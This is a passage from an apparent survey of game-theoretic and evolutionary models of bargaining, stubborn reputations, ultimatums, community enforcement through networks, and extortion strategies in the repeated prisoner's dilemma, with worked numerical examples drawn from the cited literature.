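Players also choose which stubborn demand to imitate. Abreu and Gul show that when many such demands are possible and the probability of stubbornness shrinks towards zero at the same pace on both sides, delay disappears and the players' shares become inversely proportional to their discount rates. With rates of 0.05 and 0.1, the more patient player gets two thirds. If that player demands two thirds, any incompatible demand makes the other player concede at a slower rate, and so build a reputation more slowly. When the initial probability of stubbornness is tiny, reputations take a long time to build, so even a small difference in speed makes the slower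 player almost certain to concede at once.

Abreu and Gul acknowledge that a tiny chance of irrationality is a weak basis for a theory of bargaining. They reply that Ariel Rubinstein's rival theory relies just as heavily on slight impatience between offers, and that a small initial doubt can grow into near certainty as people watch someone hold out. When *Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2015) tested the model in the laboratory, participants copied the stubborn types that the experiment had introduced, which suggests that such imitation is plausible.

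### Adding an ultimatum that forces a decision

Abreu and Gul's players can only wait or concede. *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2024) lets one player also issue an ultimatum to accept a demand or go to court, arbitration or war. Refusal leads to an outside decision that divides the joint gain, whereas refusing some ultimatums destroys it.

The person making the demand may have a good case or a bad one. Someone with a good case never concedes and issues the ultimatum whenever an opportunity arises, for instance when new evidence turns up or a lawyer agrees to take the case. These opportunities arrive at rate γ. Someone with a bad case can bluff at any time, but bluffing costs money, and a bad case loses the outside decision if the opponent has a good one. The opponent can yield or challenge the ultimatum at some cost.

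The option to issue an ultimatum changes what people infer from silence. If someone with a good case would probably have gone to court by now, each month of silence is evidence that the case is bad. When a player's reputation is still low, this effect cuts the reputation's growth rate from λ to roughly λ − γ. With λ at 0.2 and γ at 0.1, it grows about half as fast.

Not issuing an ultimatum can also improve a player's reputation. People with bad cases bluff more often as their reputation improves, and at some point they may issue ultimatums more often than people with good cases do. Not issuing one then suggests a good case, so the player's reputation grows faster than it would if ultimatums weren't possible. The bluffing stops once the opponent seems too likely to have a good case. If an ultimatum costs 30 per cent of the amount in dispute, this happens when the estimated chance reaches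 70 per cent.

Ekmekci and Zhang find that the option to issue ultimatums can help a player with a bad case only if the player's initial reputation is neither very low nor very high, and with some costs it never helps. When good cases are very rare on both sides, the option never helps and may do harm. If many different demands are possible, a player with the option gets the same share as in Abreu and Gul's model, with one change. If γ, the rate at which opportunities to issue ultimatums arrive, is higher than the player's discount rate, it replaces that rate in the formula. For example, two players with discount rates of 0.1 would split evenly without the option. If one of them has opportunities to issue ultimatums at a rate of 0.3, that player's share falls to 0.1/(0.3 + 0.1), or a quarter.

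California, Illinois and Texas forbid lawyers to threaten criminal or disciplinary action to gain an advantage in settlement talks, largely because such threats seem to favour the aggressor unfairly. Ekmekci and Zhang's results suggest that the power to threaten can also weaken the person who has it, because others notice when that person doesn't use it.

The outcome is less predictable when both sides can force a decision. According to *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (2021), an earlier version of the same work, there may be several equilibria if opportunities to do so arrive fast enough. In these equilibria, neither side's reputation grows and the negotiation can last forever.

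### What kinds of toughness others believe in

In all these models, an ordinary player can gain by imitating stubborn behaviour only to the extent that others think such behaviour possible. Schmidt's seller can hold out for 1 because the buyer believes that the cost might be 1. Nobody believes it might be 1.2, so refusing a price of 1.1 would achieve nothing. Similarly, a researcher can benefit from a reputation for blocking papers over the order of authors only if colleagues can imagine someone who really would do so.

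In *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, Schmidt (1993) studied games in which one player's favourite commitment leaves the other with no more than they could secure against any opponent. A proposer who always offers next to nothing comes close to this. If there is some chance that the first player really is committed, and that player is patient enough, they get at least the payoff from that commitment in every Nash equilibrium. Abreu and Gul find a similar result when both sides may be stubborn. As one player becomes far more patient than the other, an opponent who is not stubborn becomes almost certain to give in at once, even to the greediest demand that people think possible.

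These results may not hold if stubborn players are slightly flexible. Abreu and Gul give the example of a player who demands a certain share but would settle for 80 per cent of it. An opponent might then offer that lower amount. A stubborn player would accept it, but an ordinary one might do better by refusing and bargaining openly. The outcome could again depend on details such as who makes offers and when.

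A reputation for deterrence also requires others to believe that the player fights only when provoked. *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2025) studies a patient player who meets a series of opponents. Each opponent knows how often the player has fought but not whether those fights were provoked. The player would like to be known for fighting only when attacked, but a record of frequent fights could equally belong to someone who fights at random, and opponents gain nothing by behaving well towards such a person.

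In the simplest example, the player can build the reputation if they lose less by fighting after an attack than by fighting unprovoked, because opponents can then infer that the fights were probably responses to attacks. If the player loses less by fighting unprovoked, they do little better than someone with no reputation, provided that opponents initially see only a small chance of a principled fighter. Even in the first case, the reputation forms only if opponents consider a principled fighter much more likely than a quarrelsome one. Similarly, scientists who hear that a colleague blocked a paper can't be sure whether the colleague was provoked if they don't know what the co-authors had done.

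## Theory: many partners and networks

In the chain-store model, each challenger sees every earlier price war. News of bargaining usually spreads less reliably. A supplier's other customers may hear about a threat late, inaccurately or not at all, and those who do hear may be unable to do anything about it.

### Giving in where others can hear

Suppose again that a responder splits a pie of 1 with a proposer in every round and holds out for a share f. The responder now also bargains with m other proposers in every round, each over a separate pie. If the responder ever accepts less than f, the proposer who made that offer offers the responder nothing from then on. Each of the other proposers learns of the acceptance with probability q, and those who learn of it also offer nothing from then on.

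Accepting an offer just below f brings the responder almost f now. In every later round it costs f from the proposer who made the offer and, on average, f from each of qm others. Refusing is therefore worthwhile if

f ≤ (1 + qm) × δf/(1 − δ).

Dividing by f and multiplying by 1 − δ gives 1 − δ ≤ δ + qmδ, or

δ ≥ 1/(2 + qm).

Without an audience, qm is zero and δ must be at least 1/2, as before. With four other proposers who each have a 50% chance of hearing, qm is 2 and the threshold falls to 1/4, so the responder can hold out even if the chance of another round is only one in four.

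The formula is an illustration and comes from no published model. It assumes that:

- all the pies are the same size and the responder holds out for the same share of each;
- the same proposers return in every round;
- the others hear of a surrender before the next round or never, and hear only true reports;
- a proposer who hears of one offers zero forever;
- only one proposer at a time tries a low offer.

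Much depends on low offers coming one at a time. If all m + 1 proposers make low offers in the same round, a responder who accepts them all gains almost (m + 1)f now and loses (m + 1)f in every later round. The number of proposers cancels out, and δ must again be at least 1/2, however well news travels. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of this field, traces the principle to work by Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston on firms that compete in several markets. If the markets are identical and everyone sees everything, firms that meet in ten markets can collude no more easily than firms that meet in one, because a firm that cheats would do so in all ten at once.

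A responder's resistance can also weaken after one surrender. With δ = 0.3, the responder in the example resists at first. But if the responder gives in once and two of the four other proposers find out, only two proposers still make good offers. If one of them then tries a low offer, only one other relationship is at risk. The threshold rises to 1/2.5 = 0.4, which is above δ, so the responder accepts.

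### Strangers who punish strangers

Most research on how communities enforce good conduct uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Squeezing a partner with an ultimatum resembles defecting because it brings an immediate gain at the partner's expense.

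Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, studied whether such a community can enforce cooperation even if its members don't recognise one another. Members meet a random partner in each round and don't see what happens in other pairs. Everyone cooperates at first but defects forever after meeting a defector. After a single defection, the victim defects on the next partner, who defects on someone else, and so on until the first defector can find nobody who cooperates. The number of defectors can at most double in each round, so in a community of 1,000 the punishment takes at least ten rounds to reach everyone. People patient enough to care about this delayed punishment never defect.

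This arrangement has two weaknesses. One mistake eventually ruins cooperation for everybody, and a patient victim may prefer to keep cooperating, because passing the defection on hastens the collapse. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison 1994) showed that a milder punishment solves both problems. For example, the whole community can start afresh at random moments that everyone observes, so rare mistakes do little harm. If the punishment is only just severe enough to prevent a first defection, people who have already met a defector have no reason to keep cooperating, since others are defecting anyway.

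The repair works less well in large groups. Wolitzky notes that it holds for a community of fixed size as mistakes become rarer, but not for a fixed rate of mistakes as the community grows. People who always defect do even more damage. Wolitzky and Takuo Sugaya proved that if each person has a small, fixed chance of being such a defector, almost everyone in a large enough anonymous population ends up defecting, however patient the others are. One more defector makes almost no difference to what the population does, so a rational person has little to fear from defecting too.

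Contagion is also harder to apply to ultimatums, because refusing one costs the responder money, whereas defecting to punish someone in the prisoner's dilemma brings an immediate gain. Wolitzky discusses a similar case in which customers meet a new seller every round, and each seller chooses whether to supply good or bad quality. A customer who gets one bad product should still buy from the next seller, who is probably honest. Similarly, a scientist whom one colleague has threatened has no reason to walk away from a paper with another. Economists have extended contagion to some games of this type, but only with much more intricate plans, such as a long opening phase in which defections have no immediate consequences. Simple contagion is therefore weak support for the idea that a community of strangers would deter ultimatums.

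Information about particular people works better. Kandori also showed that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes systematically with conduct. Heller and Mohlin (2017) found in *Observations on Cooperation* that cooperation can survive a few committed players if people see some of a partner's past actions. Sugaya and Wolitzky showed that gossip, in which people tell each partner what they think of everyone else, can sustain cooperation in large populations where personal experience alone would fail.

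### How fast and how far news travels

Raub and Weesie (1990) built probably the first game-theoretic model of network effects, according to Raub, Frey and Buskens (2014). They compared people who learn nothing about their partners' other dealings, people who learn everything immediately, and people who learn after a delay. The longer the delay, the harder it is to sustain efficient cooperation.

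If news of a surrender reaches the other proposers d rounds late, they keep offering f in the meantime, and the condition for the responder with an audience becomes 2δ + qmδ^(1+d) ≥ 1. With qm = 2, the required δ rises from 0.25 without a delay to 0.37 with a delay of one round, 0.42 with two and 0.49 with five. A five-round delay therefore removes almost all of the audience's value to a responder of moderate patience.

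A person's position in a network matters for the same reason. In *Cooperation with Network Monitoring*, Wolitzky (2012) studied people who see only what their neighbours do and who stop cooperating for good once they see someone else fall short. When the network never changes, a person two links away from whoever fell short reacts one round later than a neighbour. The loss of that person's cooperation is therefore weighted by δ² rather than δ, and at three links by δ³. If everyone else contributes equally, the sum of these weights measures how much a person loses by falling short.

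| Position among five people | Total weight, δ = 0.5 | Total weight, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| End of a line | 0.94 | 3.10 |
| Next to the end of a line | 1.38 | 3.34 |
| Middle of a line | 1.50 | 3.42 |
| Any position, if everyone sees everyone | 2.00 | 3.60 |

At δ = 0.5, the person in the middle of the line has 60 per cent more to lose than the person at the end. At δ = 0.9, the difference is only about 10 per cent, because patient people mind slow punishment almost as much as fast punishment. People with more to lose can credibly cooperate more, so the others don't contribute equally, which widens the gap. Wolitzky shows that more central people can sustain more cooperation and that adding links to the network never reduces the cooperation anyone can sustain.

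A 2014 correction to the theorem adds an assumption about the people who pass the news along. In Wolitzky's corrected version, it is enough that whenever one person benefits from another's good conduct, everyone on a shortest path between them does too. People with no stake in the offender's conduct have no reason to respond to a misdeed, so the news can stop with them.

When each person can keep up only a limited number of relationships, the best arrangement is a clique, in which everyone deals with everyone else. Ali and Miller (2013) showed this in *Enforcing Cooperation in Networked Societies* for partners who meet in pairs at random times. In a clique, the first people to hear about a misdeed are the offender's other partners.

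The evidence is less encouraging than the models. *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation* (Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of Raub and Weesie's model in which 156 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in groups of six. Reputation effects in the networks did not promote cooperation.

Refusing also protects the responder's reputation less if other proposers sometimes hear, falsely, that he or she gave in. If r is the chance of such a false report, the threshold becomes 1/(2 + (q − r)m). With q = 0.5, m = 4 and r = 0.2, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.31. If false reports are as common as true ones (r = q), it returns to 1/2.

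It is hard to get people to report honestly. When buyers and sellers on eBay could rate each other, sellers often retaliated against bad ratings with bad ratings of their own, which gave cheated buyers a reason to keep quiet. According to Wolitzky's survey, eBay stopped letting sellers rate buyers in 2008, probably for this reason. Victims may also not know whom to warn. *Seeking Relationship Support* cites a study of a 36-employee start-up in which people's knowledge of one another's connections was only 15 to 48 per cent accurate.

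### Why victims keep quiet

Victims may prefer to stay silent even when they can prove what happened and know whom to tell. *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) illustrates one reason with a three-person example.

Ann, Bob and Carol work together in pairs. Each pair meets at random times, on average once a year, and everyone discounts the future at 10 per cent a year. At each meeting, each partner chooses an effort level a, which lowers their own payoff by a² and raises the other's by a + a². If both choose the same a, each gets a. A partner who makes no effort while the other chooses a gets a + a².

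If Bob alone punishes Ann for shirking on him, the most effort they can sustain is 10. At that level, Ann would gain 10² = 100 by shirking, which equals the value of 10 a year forever at a discount rate of 10 per cent. If everyone had to reveal the truth, Ann would lose both partners after shirking on one, and all three could sustain an effort of 20.

When people choose what to reveal, Ann might shirk on Bob and then reach Carol before Bob does. Allowing for this, the threat of permanent exclusion could deter Ann from shirking at an effort of about 13.2 if Bob would report her. But Bob gains more by staying silent. If he tells Carol the truth, they exclude Ann and cooperate at an effort of 10, which is worth 110 to him. If he says nothing, Carol makes an effort of 13.2, and he can shirk on her for an immediate gain of about 188.

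Bob keeps quiet because he has already lost Ann. While she was in good standing, he would have lost both relationships by shirking on Carol. Now he would lose only one, so he has less reason to behave well. The same temptation exists at any effort above 10. Ali and Miller prove that permanent exclusion therefore never does better than leaving each pair to enforce its own agreements.

Forgiveness restores Bob's motive to report Ann and keep cooperating with Carol, because he wants to be in good standing when Ann returns. With n people who meet at rate λ and discount the future at rate r, some form of temporary exclusion does better than permanent exclusion whenever r < 2λ(n − 3). At one meeting a year and a discount rate of 10 per cent, four people are enough. Offenders have to return on different dates. If the community forgave everyone on the same day, a second offender would lose nothing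 by joining the first, and temporary exclusion would do no better than permanent exclusion.

Rewarding whistleblowers doesn't generally solve the problem, but publishing who met whom does if people can also prove what happened at the meeting, because silence about a meeting that everyone knows took place then looks like guilt. Author lists make some meetings in science public, but only for published papers. A threat made in a private email leaves no public trace, and if it stops a paper from being published, the paper leaves none either.

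Third parties need a reason to take part as well. Suppose Ann can gain 5 by cheating Bob and values her friendship with Carol at 8. Losing Carol would be enough to deter her, but if Carol values her friendship with Bob at only 2, Ann can pay her slightly more than 2 to stay friends and still come out ahead. Wolitzky describes a model by Dean Karlan and colleagues in which a chain of friends deters cheating only as much as its weakest link allows. In two shantytowns in Lima, they found that weak links did limit how well such chains predicted lending.

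Exclusion can also hurt those who exclude, as when a research team expels its only statistician. Even so, Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989) showed in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* that a group can credibly threaten to expel defectors even when it would rather not lose members, and even when everyone knows which round is the last.

The best length of exclusion may depend on who sets it. In an experiment by Solda and colleagues (2018), longer exclusion made people cooperate more after they returned, but this effect was weaker when group members had voted on the length. Quicker readmission also led to less retaliation, especially after a vote. A scientific community with no central authority resembles a group that sets its own penalties, so long boycotts may work less well there than the models of patient, unresentful players imply.

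### One player against several

An audience can also strengthen the person making demands, as when the chain store faces its challengers one after another. In *Reputation in the Simultaneous Play of Multiple Opponents*, Fudenberg and Kreps (1987) studied the case where the challengers arrive together and watch one another's contests. Adding opponents strengthens the incumbent's reputation under some conditions, just as it does when they arrive in sequence. Under other conditions the effect is very different, and the incumbent may prefer opponents who can't see one another.

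A simple example suggests why. Ten firms enter ten towns at once, one in each, and the chain fights all of them in the hope that they will leave. One firm turns out to be too stubborn ever to leave. If the other nine couldn't see what happened in that town, the chain would share it immediately and keep fighting elsewhere. But they can see it, so sharing would show them that the chain is willing to give way. The chain must either keep fighting a firm that will never leave or give up in all ten towns. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's indebted government is in the same position with its creditors.

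*Competition, Reputation, and Market Power* similarly concludes that facing several long-lived opponents instead of one can severely restrict a very patient player's ability to build a reputation. The order in which a player meets strong and weak opponents also matters. In *Signaling in dynamic contests with heterogeneous rivals*, Catepillán, Figueroa and Lemus (2026) found that how much a challenger wants to impress future rivals depends on how strong those rivals are, and what the challenger must give up to do so depends on the strength of its present rivals.

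Khachatryan and Lukyanov (2025), in *Entry Deterrence with Partial Reputation Spillovers*, studied what happens when news from one town only sometimes reaches the next. Suppose there are two towns, the chain store has the same payoffs as before, and firms see a 60 per cent chance that the chain enjoys price wars. A firm enters the first town anyway, perhaps by mistake. The second firm will stay out unless it hears that the chain shared. Fighting costs an ordinary chain 1, while sharing costs it 2 if the second firm finds out. An ordinary chain therefore fights if the chance that news gets through is at least one half, and shares otherwise.

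Khachatryan and Lukyanov also state that better news makes later entry more likely, because firms notice concessions as well as fights. In this example, that holds only while the chain still shares. If news gets through 40 per cent of the time, it can expose a bluffing chain, and the second firm enters with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. At 60 per cent, the chain fights whatever its type, and the second firm stays out.

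### Partners who can go elsewhere

Networks limit ultimatums even when nobody remembers anything, because a responder who can deal with someone else needs a better offer. Suppose two biologists each want to write a paper with the same statistician, and each paper is worth 1. In every round, a randomly chosen biologist meets the statistician, and a coin toss decides which of the two makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the other accepts, both leave and similar people take their places. If not, everyone waits for the next round. This is a small case of the economist Mihai Manea's 2011 model of bargaining on networks.

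Let s be the statistician's expected payoff at the start of a round and b each biologist's. A responder accepts anything worth at least as much as waiting, so a proposer offers the statistician δs or a biologist δb and keeps the rest. The statistician takes part in every round and each biologist in half of them, which gives

s = ½(1 − δb) + ½δs

b = ¼(1 − δs) + ¾δb.

The solution is s = 2/(4 − δ) and b = 1/(4 − δ). With δ = 0.9, the statistician expects 0.65 and each biologist 0.32. A biologist who makes the offer must give the statistician at least 0.58 and can keep at most 0.42. If the statistician could work with only one biologist, the two would expect 0.5 each, and the biologist could keep 0.55 when making the offer. Having a second biologist reduces what the first can get with an ultimatum by almost a quarter, even though the two biologists never communicate.

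The alternative helps a responder only if they can wait for it. As δ approaches zero, a responder will accept almost nothing, however many other partners there are. The statistician, whom neither biologist can replace, gains power as a proposer and keeps 0.71 instead of 0.55.

### What a network needs in order to deter

Alternatives also determine whether partners will act on what they hear. In the earlier example, the proposer gains 10 from a successful demand, has a 30 per cent chance of success and loses 2 at once by withdrawing. The demand pays unless W, the full cost of withdrawing, exceeds about 4.3. With δ = 0.5, a present partner who responds to the failed demand by costing the proposer 1 in every later round raises W only to 3. If four other partners would impose the same penalty, and each has an even chance of hearing about the failed demand, the expected value of W rises to 5 and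 the demand no longer pays.

| What the other four partners do | W | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| They hear nothing | 3.0 | Issue the demand |
| They hear before the next round and all act on it | 5.0 | Stay silent |
| They hear two rounds later | 3.5 | Issue the demand |
| They hear the same story about a silent colleague with probability 0.3 | 3.8 | Issue the demand |
| They hear in time, but only one of them can do without the proposer | 3.5 | Issue the demand |

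A good network can thus make up for a lack of patience. In the earlier example, the same proposer refrained from threats only when δ rose to 0.75. But news must spread quickly and be accurate, and those who hear it must be able to exclude the offender without losing much. A laboratory head with the only suitable microscope can threaten one co-author after another even when the rest know about it, because they all still need the microscope.

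## Evolutionary models without a network

Evolutionary game theory drops the assumption, made in the theories above, that players work out what others will do next. Each player follows a fixed rule, such as rejecting anything below 40 per cent. Rules that earn more become more common, because their users have more offspring or because other people copy them. Occasionally a rule changes at random. Players don't look ahead, so they never reject a low offer for the sake of better ones later. But a rule of rejecting low offers can still spread if the people who follow it earn more over all their dealings than those who don't.

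The folk theorems don't determine which division patient players will settle on. An evolutionary model can show which divisions a population tends to reach and which survive when a few people behave differently. The results depend heavily on which rules of behaviour the modeller allows. The models in this section use well-mixed populations, in which anyone can meet anyone else.

### When others know what you have accepted

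Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, gave each player two numbers: the share p that the player offers as a proposer and the acceptance threshold q that the player applies as a responder. Everyone plays both roles equally often. To see what drives the outcome, they first allowed only a high offer h and a low offer l, both below one half. Three kinds of player then matter:

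- a *greedy* player offers l and accepts anything;
- a *lenient* player offers h and accepts anything;
- a *strict* player offers h and accepts only h.

A fourth kind of player, who offers l but demands h, soon dies out. The table shows what each player earns from two games with the same partner, one in each role, when h = 0.4 and l = 0.1.

| Player | Against a greedy partner | Against a lenient partner | Against a strict partner |
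|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Lenient | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Strict | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Lenient and strict players earn the same as long as everyone offers 0.4. But random changes keep producing a few greedy players, and lenient players do slightly better against them because they accept the 0.1 that strict players refuse. Lenient players therefore slowly replace strict ones. Once lenient players make up more than two thirds of the population, a greedy newcomer earns more than everyone else, and greedy players spread until nobody makes a high offer. The population thus reaches the subgame-perfect equilibrium even though no player reasons about the game.

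Now suppose that proposers sometimes find out that a responder accepts low offers. People who usually offer 0.4 then offer lenient and greedy responders slightly less, say an average of 0.35. When a lenient player meets a strict one, the lenient player now earns 0.95 and the strict player 1.05. Strict players therefore increase relative to lenient ones when greedy players are rare, which stops the slow shift towards greed. Nowak and colleagues show that any reduction, however small, has this effect.

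Greedy players can still take over if they are common enough at the start. In a population of only greedy and strict players, the strict ones take over if they start at more than 35 per cent of it (40 per cent without the information). Random disturbances can move a population from one outcome to the other. The strict outcome is easier to reach, so it prevails in the long run.

In the full version, 100 players can choose any offer p and acceptance threshold q, and each plays about 50 games in each role per generation. A fraction w of the population hears about each accepted offer. Proposers offer either their usual p or the lowest amount they know the responder has accepted, whichever is smaller. One time in ten, they try a slightly lower offer. When w is zero, offers and thresholds end up close to zero. They approach one half as w rises or as each player plays more games.

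A rough calculation, which is not part of the original model, suggests how widely news must spread for rejecting a low offer to be worthwhile. Suppose everyone offers 0.40 and one proposer tries 0.35. A responder who accepts gets 0.35 now but loses 0.05 in every later game with a proposer who has heard about it. If each later proposer has heard with probability w and the responder has 25 games left in that role, the expected loss is 25 × w × 0.05, which exceeds 0.35 only if w is above 0.28. With 50 games left, w must be above 0.14. In the reduced game, a little information was enough because strict players lose nothing while everyone offers 0.40. Here, proposers keep testing lower offers, so a strict responder keeps giving up payoffs to maintain a reputation.

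Only the responder has a reputation in the model, as in the theory of two players who meet again, so it can't be used to test whether a proposer's bad reputation would deter ultimatums.

### How much the result depends on the set-up

Nowak and colleagues excluded players whose p and q add up to more than 1, arguing that people should not demand more as responders than they keep as proposers. They acknowledge that this restriction matters. Without it, a proposer who knows the responder's threshold exactly has to meet it, so the responder in effect sets the offer, and responders evolve to take almost everything. The fair split at high levels of information therefore comes partly from the restriction.

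Debove, Baumard and André (2016), in *Models of the evolution of fairness in the ultimatum game*, reviewed 36 models of how fairness might evolve and rebuilt five of them as simulations. They ran Nowak and colleagues' model with and without the restriction and pointed out its consequences. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, built a version without it. In their version, proposers know the responder's threshold with probability s and can evolve any response to it, including offering more than usual.

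When s is zero, offers and thresholds stay low. As s rises, thresholds rise, because responders with high thresholds lose deals only with proposers who don't know their thresholds, and get better offers from those who do. Offers to unknown responders rise too, since more of them would reject a low one. So a modest chance of recognition can protect even responders the proposer knows nothing about. When s reaches 1, responders take nearly the whole sum. Akdeniz and van Veelen doubt that this happens in real life, because the rules of the game make it easier for proposers to commit themselves than for responders.

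They also point out that reputation is only one way to learn a responder's threshold. Proposers want to know it, and responders want it known unless it is low. Responders might therefore signal toughness through their manner or talk, even if no one has seen them bargain before.

Some evolutionary models produce rejections without giving proposers any information about responders. They rely on mistakes costing proposers more than responders. A responder who refuses 1 euro out of 10 loses only that euro, while a proposer who offers 1 euro to someone who would have accepted 2 but not 1 loses the 8 euros he could have kept. If random changes keep creating responders who reject low offers, selection removes them slowly, and proposers do better by offering more as a precaution.

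Akdeniz and van Veelen re-examined two well-known models of this kind and found that the results came mainly from how the models generated new rules. Each new threshold was a random number between 0 and 1, averaging one half, so random change kept pushing thresholds up. When new thresholds instead differed only slightly from existing ones, in either direction, offers and thresholds fell considerably. In these models, a threshold of zero should also be the most common, with higher ones progressively rarer. In pooled experimental data, however, thresholds between 25 and 50 per cent were more common than those below 25 per cent. This counts against explanations in which refusing never brings a benefit, though it doesn't show that the benefit comes from reputation.

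### When a longer future helps the unfair side

The players in Nowak and colleagues' model need never meet the same partner twice. In *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026) let the same proposer and responder play repeatedly, with probability δ of another round. In each round, the proposer offers 0.5 or 0.05 and the responder simultaneously demands 0.5 or 0.05. If the offer is below the demand, both get nothing.

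Each player remembers only the other's last move and follows one of four rules: always play high, always play low, copy that move, or play the opposite. Copiers start high. Proposers and responders form separate populations, so a rule that succeeds among proposers doesn't spread to responders.

Suppose everyone copies. Every offer and every demand is then 0.5. Now a proposer arrives who always offers 0.05. In the first round the responder demands 0.5 and both get nothing. In the second round the responder copies the low offer by demanding only 0.05, and the proposer keeps 0.95 from then on. Compared with offering half, the proposer loses 0.5 once and gains 0.45 in every later round. The low offers pay if

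0.45 × δ/(1 − δ) > 0.5,

which means that δ is above 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. In general, the critical value is (1 − h)/(1 − l). At 0.53 the players expect only about two rounds in total, so almost any lasting relationship is above it.

In most repeated games, a longer future protects cooperation because cheaters have more to lose. Here the responder resists for only one round, so the cost to the proposer is fixed, while the reward for outlasting the resistance grows with the length of the relationship. In the earlier rule for ultimatums, when δ = 0.3, D (the full cost of insisting) is 0.5 − 0.19 = 0.31, so the proposer loses by making the low offer. When δ = 0.9, D is 0.5 − 4.05 = −3.55, so the proposer gains by making the low offer and waiting out the refusal.

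A responder who always demands 0.5 deters such proposers better. A proposer who always offers 0.05 gets nothing from this responder, while one who copies gets 0.5 in every round. Mandal and colleagues find that the combination of a copying proposer and an always-high responder resists consistently unfair players of both kinds at every δ.

This protection can fail because, while all offers are high, responders who copy earn as much as those who always demand the high share. Copying responders can therefore become common by chance, as lenient players did in the game with three kinds of player, and unfair proposers can then exploit them. Always demanding the high share thus fails Mandal and colleagues' test of stability against unfair proposers who arrive together with copying responders.

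Their long-run simulations follow the same pattern. They started with 50 proposers and 50 responders who all played low, let new rules appear at random and looked at the population after 100,000 generations. At δ = 0.3, most fair play came from copying proposers matched with either copying or always-high responders. At δ = 0.9, pairs of copiers had almost disappeared, unfair pairs were more common and overall fairness was lower. The remaining fairness came mainly from copying proposers matched with always-high responders. Fairness also declined in larger populations, because consistently unfair play is stable and chance is less likely to dislodge it.

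### One-step memory and simultaneous moves

The critical value of 0.53 depends on how soon the responder yields. If the responder instead rejects low offers for k rounds, demanding 0.5, before giving in, the proposer earns nothing for those k rounds and 0.95 in each round afterwards. Making low offers is then better for the proposer than a steady 0.5 only if δᵏ is above 0.53. This extension of the model gives the following values.

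| Refusals before the responder yields | δ above which low offers pay |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.94 |

A longer memory thus allows more resistance, but a sufficiently patient proposer can outlast any responder who is certain to yield eventually. Resistance doesn't require memory, since the always-high responder remembers nothing and never yields. The model therefore shows that patience favours the proposer when responders give in after a predictable number of refusals. It gives no general reason to expect long relationships to be unfair.

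Copying responders succeed in short relationships because moves are simultaneous, so they answer the previous offer instead of the present one. In the ordinary ultimatum game, where the offer comes first, a responder who copied it would accept everything. A proposer could then keep 0.95 from the first round, and low offers would be profitable at any δ. Yielding after a few refusals is dangerous whoever moves first.

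The same team's *Stochastic ultimatum game* (Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty, 2026) lets the responder answer the present offer and adds a natural resource that shrinks when the players reach a deal and recovers when they don't. When the resource regrew quickly, fairness stayed high and varied little with δ. When it regrew slowly, low offers often met high demands while the resource was depleted, because a failed deal let it recover. In large populations with slow regrowth, fairness was lowest at intermediate values of δ. The sharp drop at 0.53 may therefore occur only in games with simultaneous moves, though the changing resource makes the two models hard to compare.

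### Extortion as a standing ultimatum

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can issue an ultimatum without making any offer. With the usual payoffs, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies that fix the relation between the two players' average payoffs over a very long game, whatever the other player does. In *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) give a simpler proof and ask whether such strategies could spread.

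An *extortion* strategy ensures that

sX − P = χ(sY − P),

where sX is the extorter's average payoff, sY is the partner's, and P is the payoff from mutual defection, here 1. The factor χ is greater than 1. With χ = 3, the extorter's gain over mutual defection is always three times the partner's.

The extorter achieves this by choosing how often to cooperate after each possible outcome of the last round. Hilbe and colleagues' equations allow many such sets of probabilities. One that works for χ = 3 is:

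- after both cooperated, cooperate 11 times in 13;
- after cooperating alone, cooperate half the time;
- after defecting against a cooperator, cooperate 7 times in 26;
- after both defected, always defect.

Against a partner who always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds. Both players get 3 in those rounds. In the other 4, the extorter gets 5 and the partner gets nothing. The extorter therefore averages 41/11, or about 3.73, and the partner averages 21/11, or about 1.91. The table gives the results against several partners, calculated the same way.

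| Partner's rule | Extorter's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Toss a coin in every round | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Extort with χ = 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cooperate only if both made the same move last time | 2.36 | 1.45 |

Both players earn more the more the partner cooperates, so a partner who cares only about his or her own payoff does best to cooperate always. Extortion is therefore a standing ultimatum in which the partner can accept a quarter of the joint gain or refuse and leave both players with 1. Refusing lowers the partner's payoff by 0.91 and the extorter's by 2.73, so an extorter who could change strategy might want to back down when a partner holds out. The threat is credible only because the extorter's rule does not allow this.

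### Why extorters do badly against each other

Two extorters can't each get three times as much as the other. The only payoffs that satisfy both demands are 1 and 1. If both follow the rule above, they eventually defect in the same round, and neither cooperates again. A successful extorter gains imitators, so it meets more extorters and loses its advantage.

The figures in the table imply that, in a large population of extorters and unconditional cooperators, extortion stops spreading when four players in nine extort. Both types then average about 2.5, compared with 3 if everyone cooperated. If one player in ten is an extorter, extorters average 3.45 and cooperators 2.89, so extortion spreads. If eight in ten are extorters, they average 1.55 and cooperators 2.13, so extortion declines.

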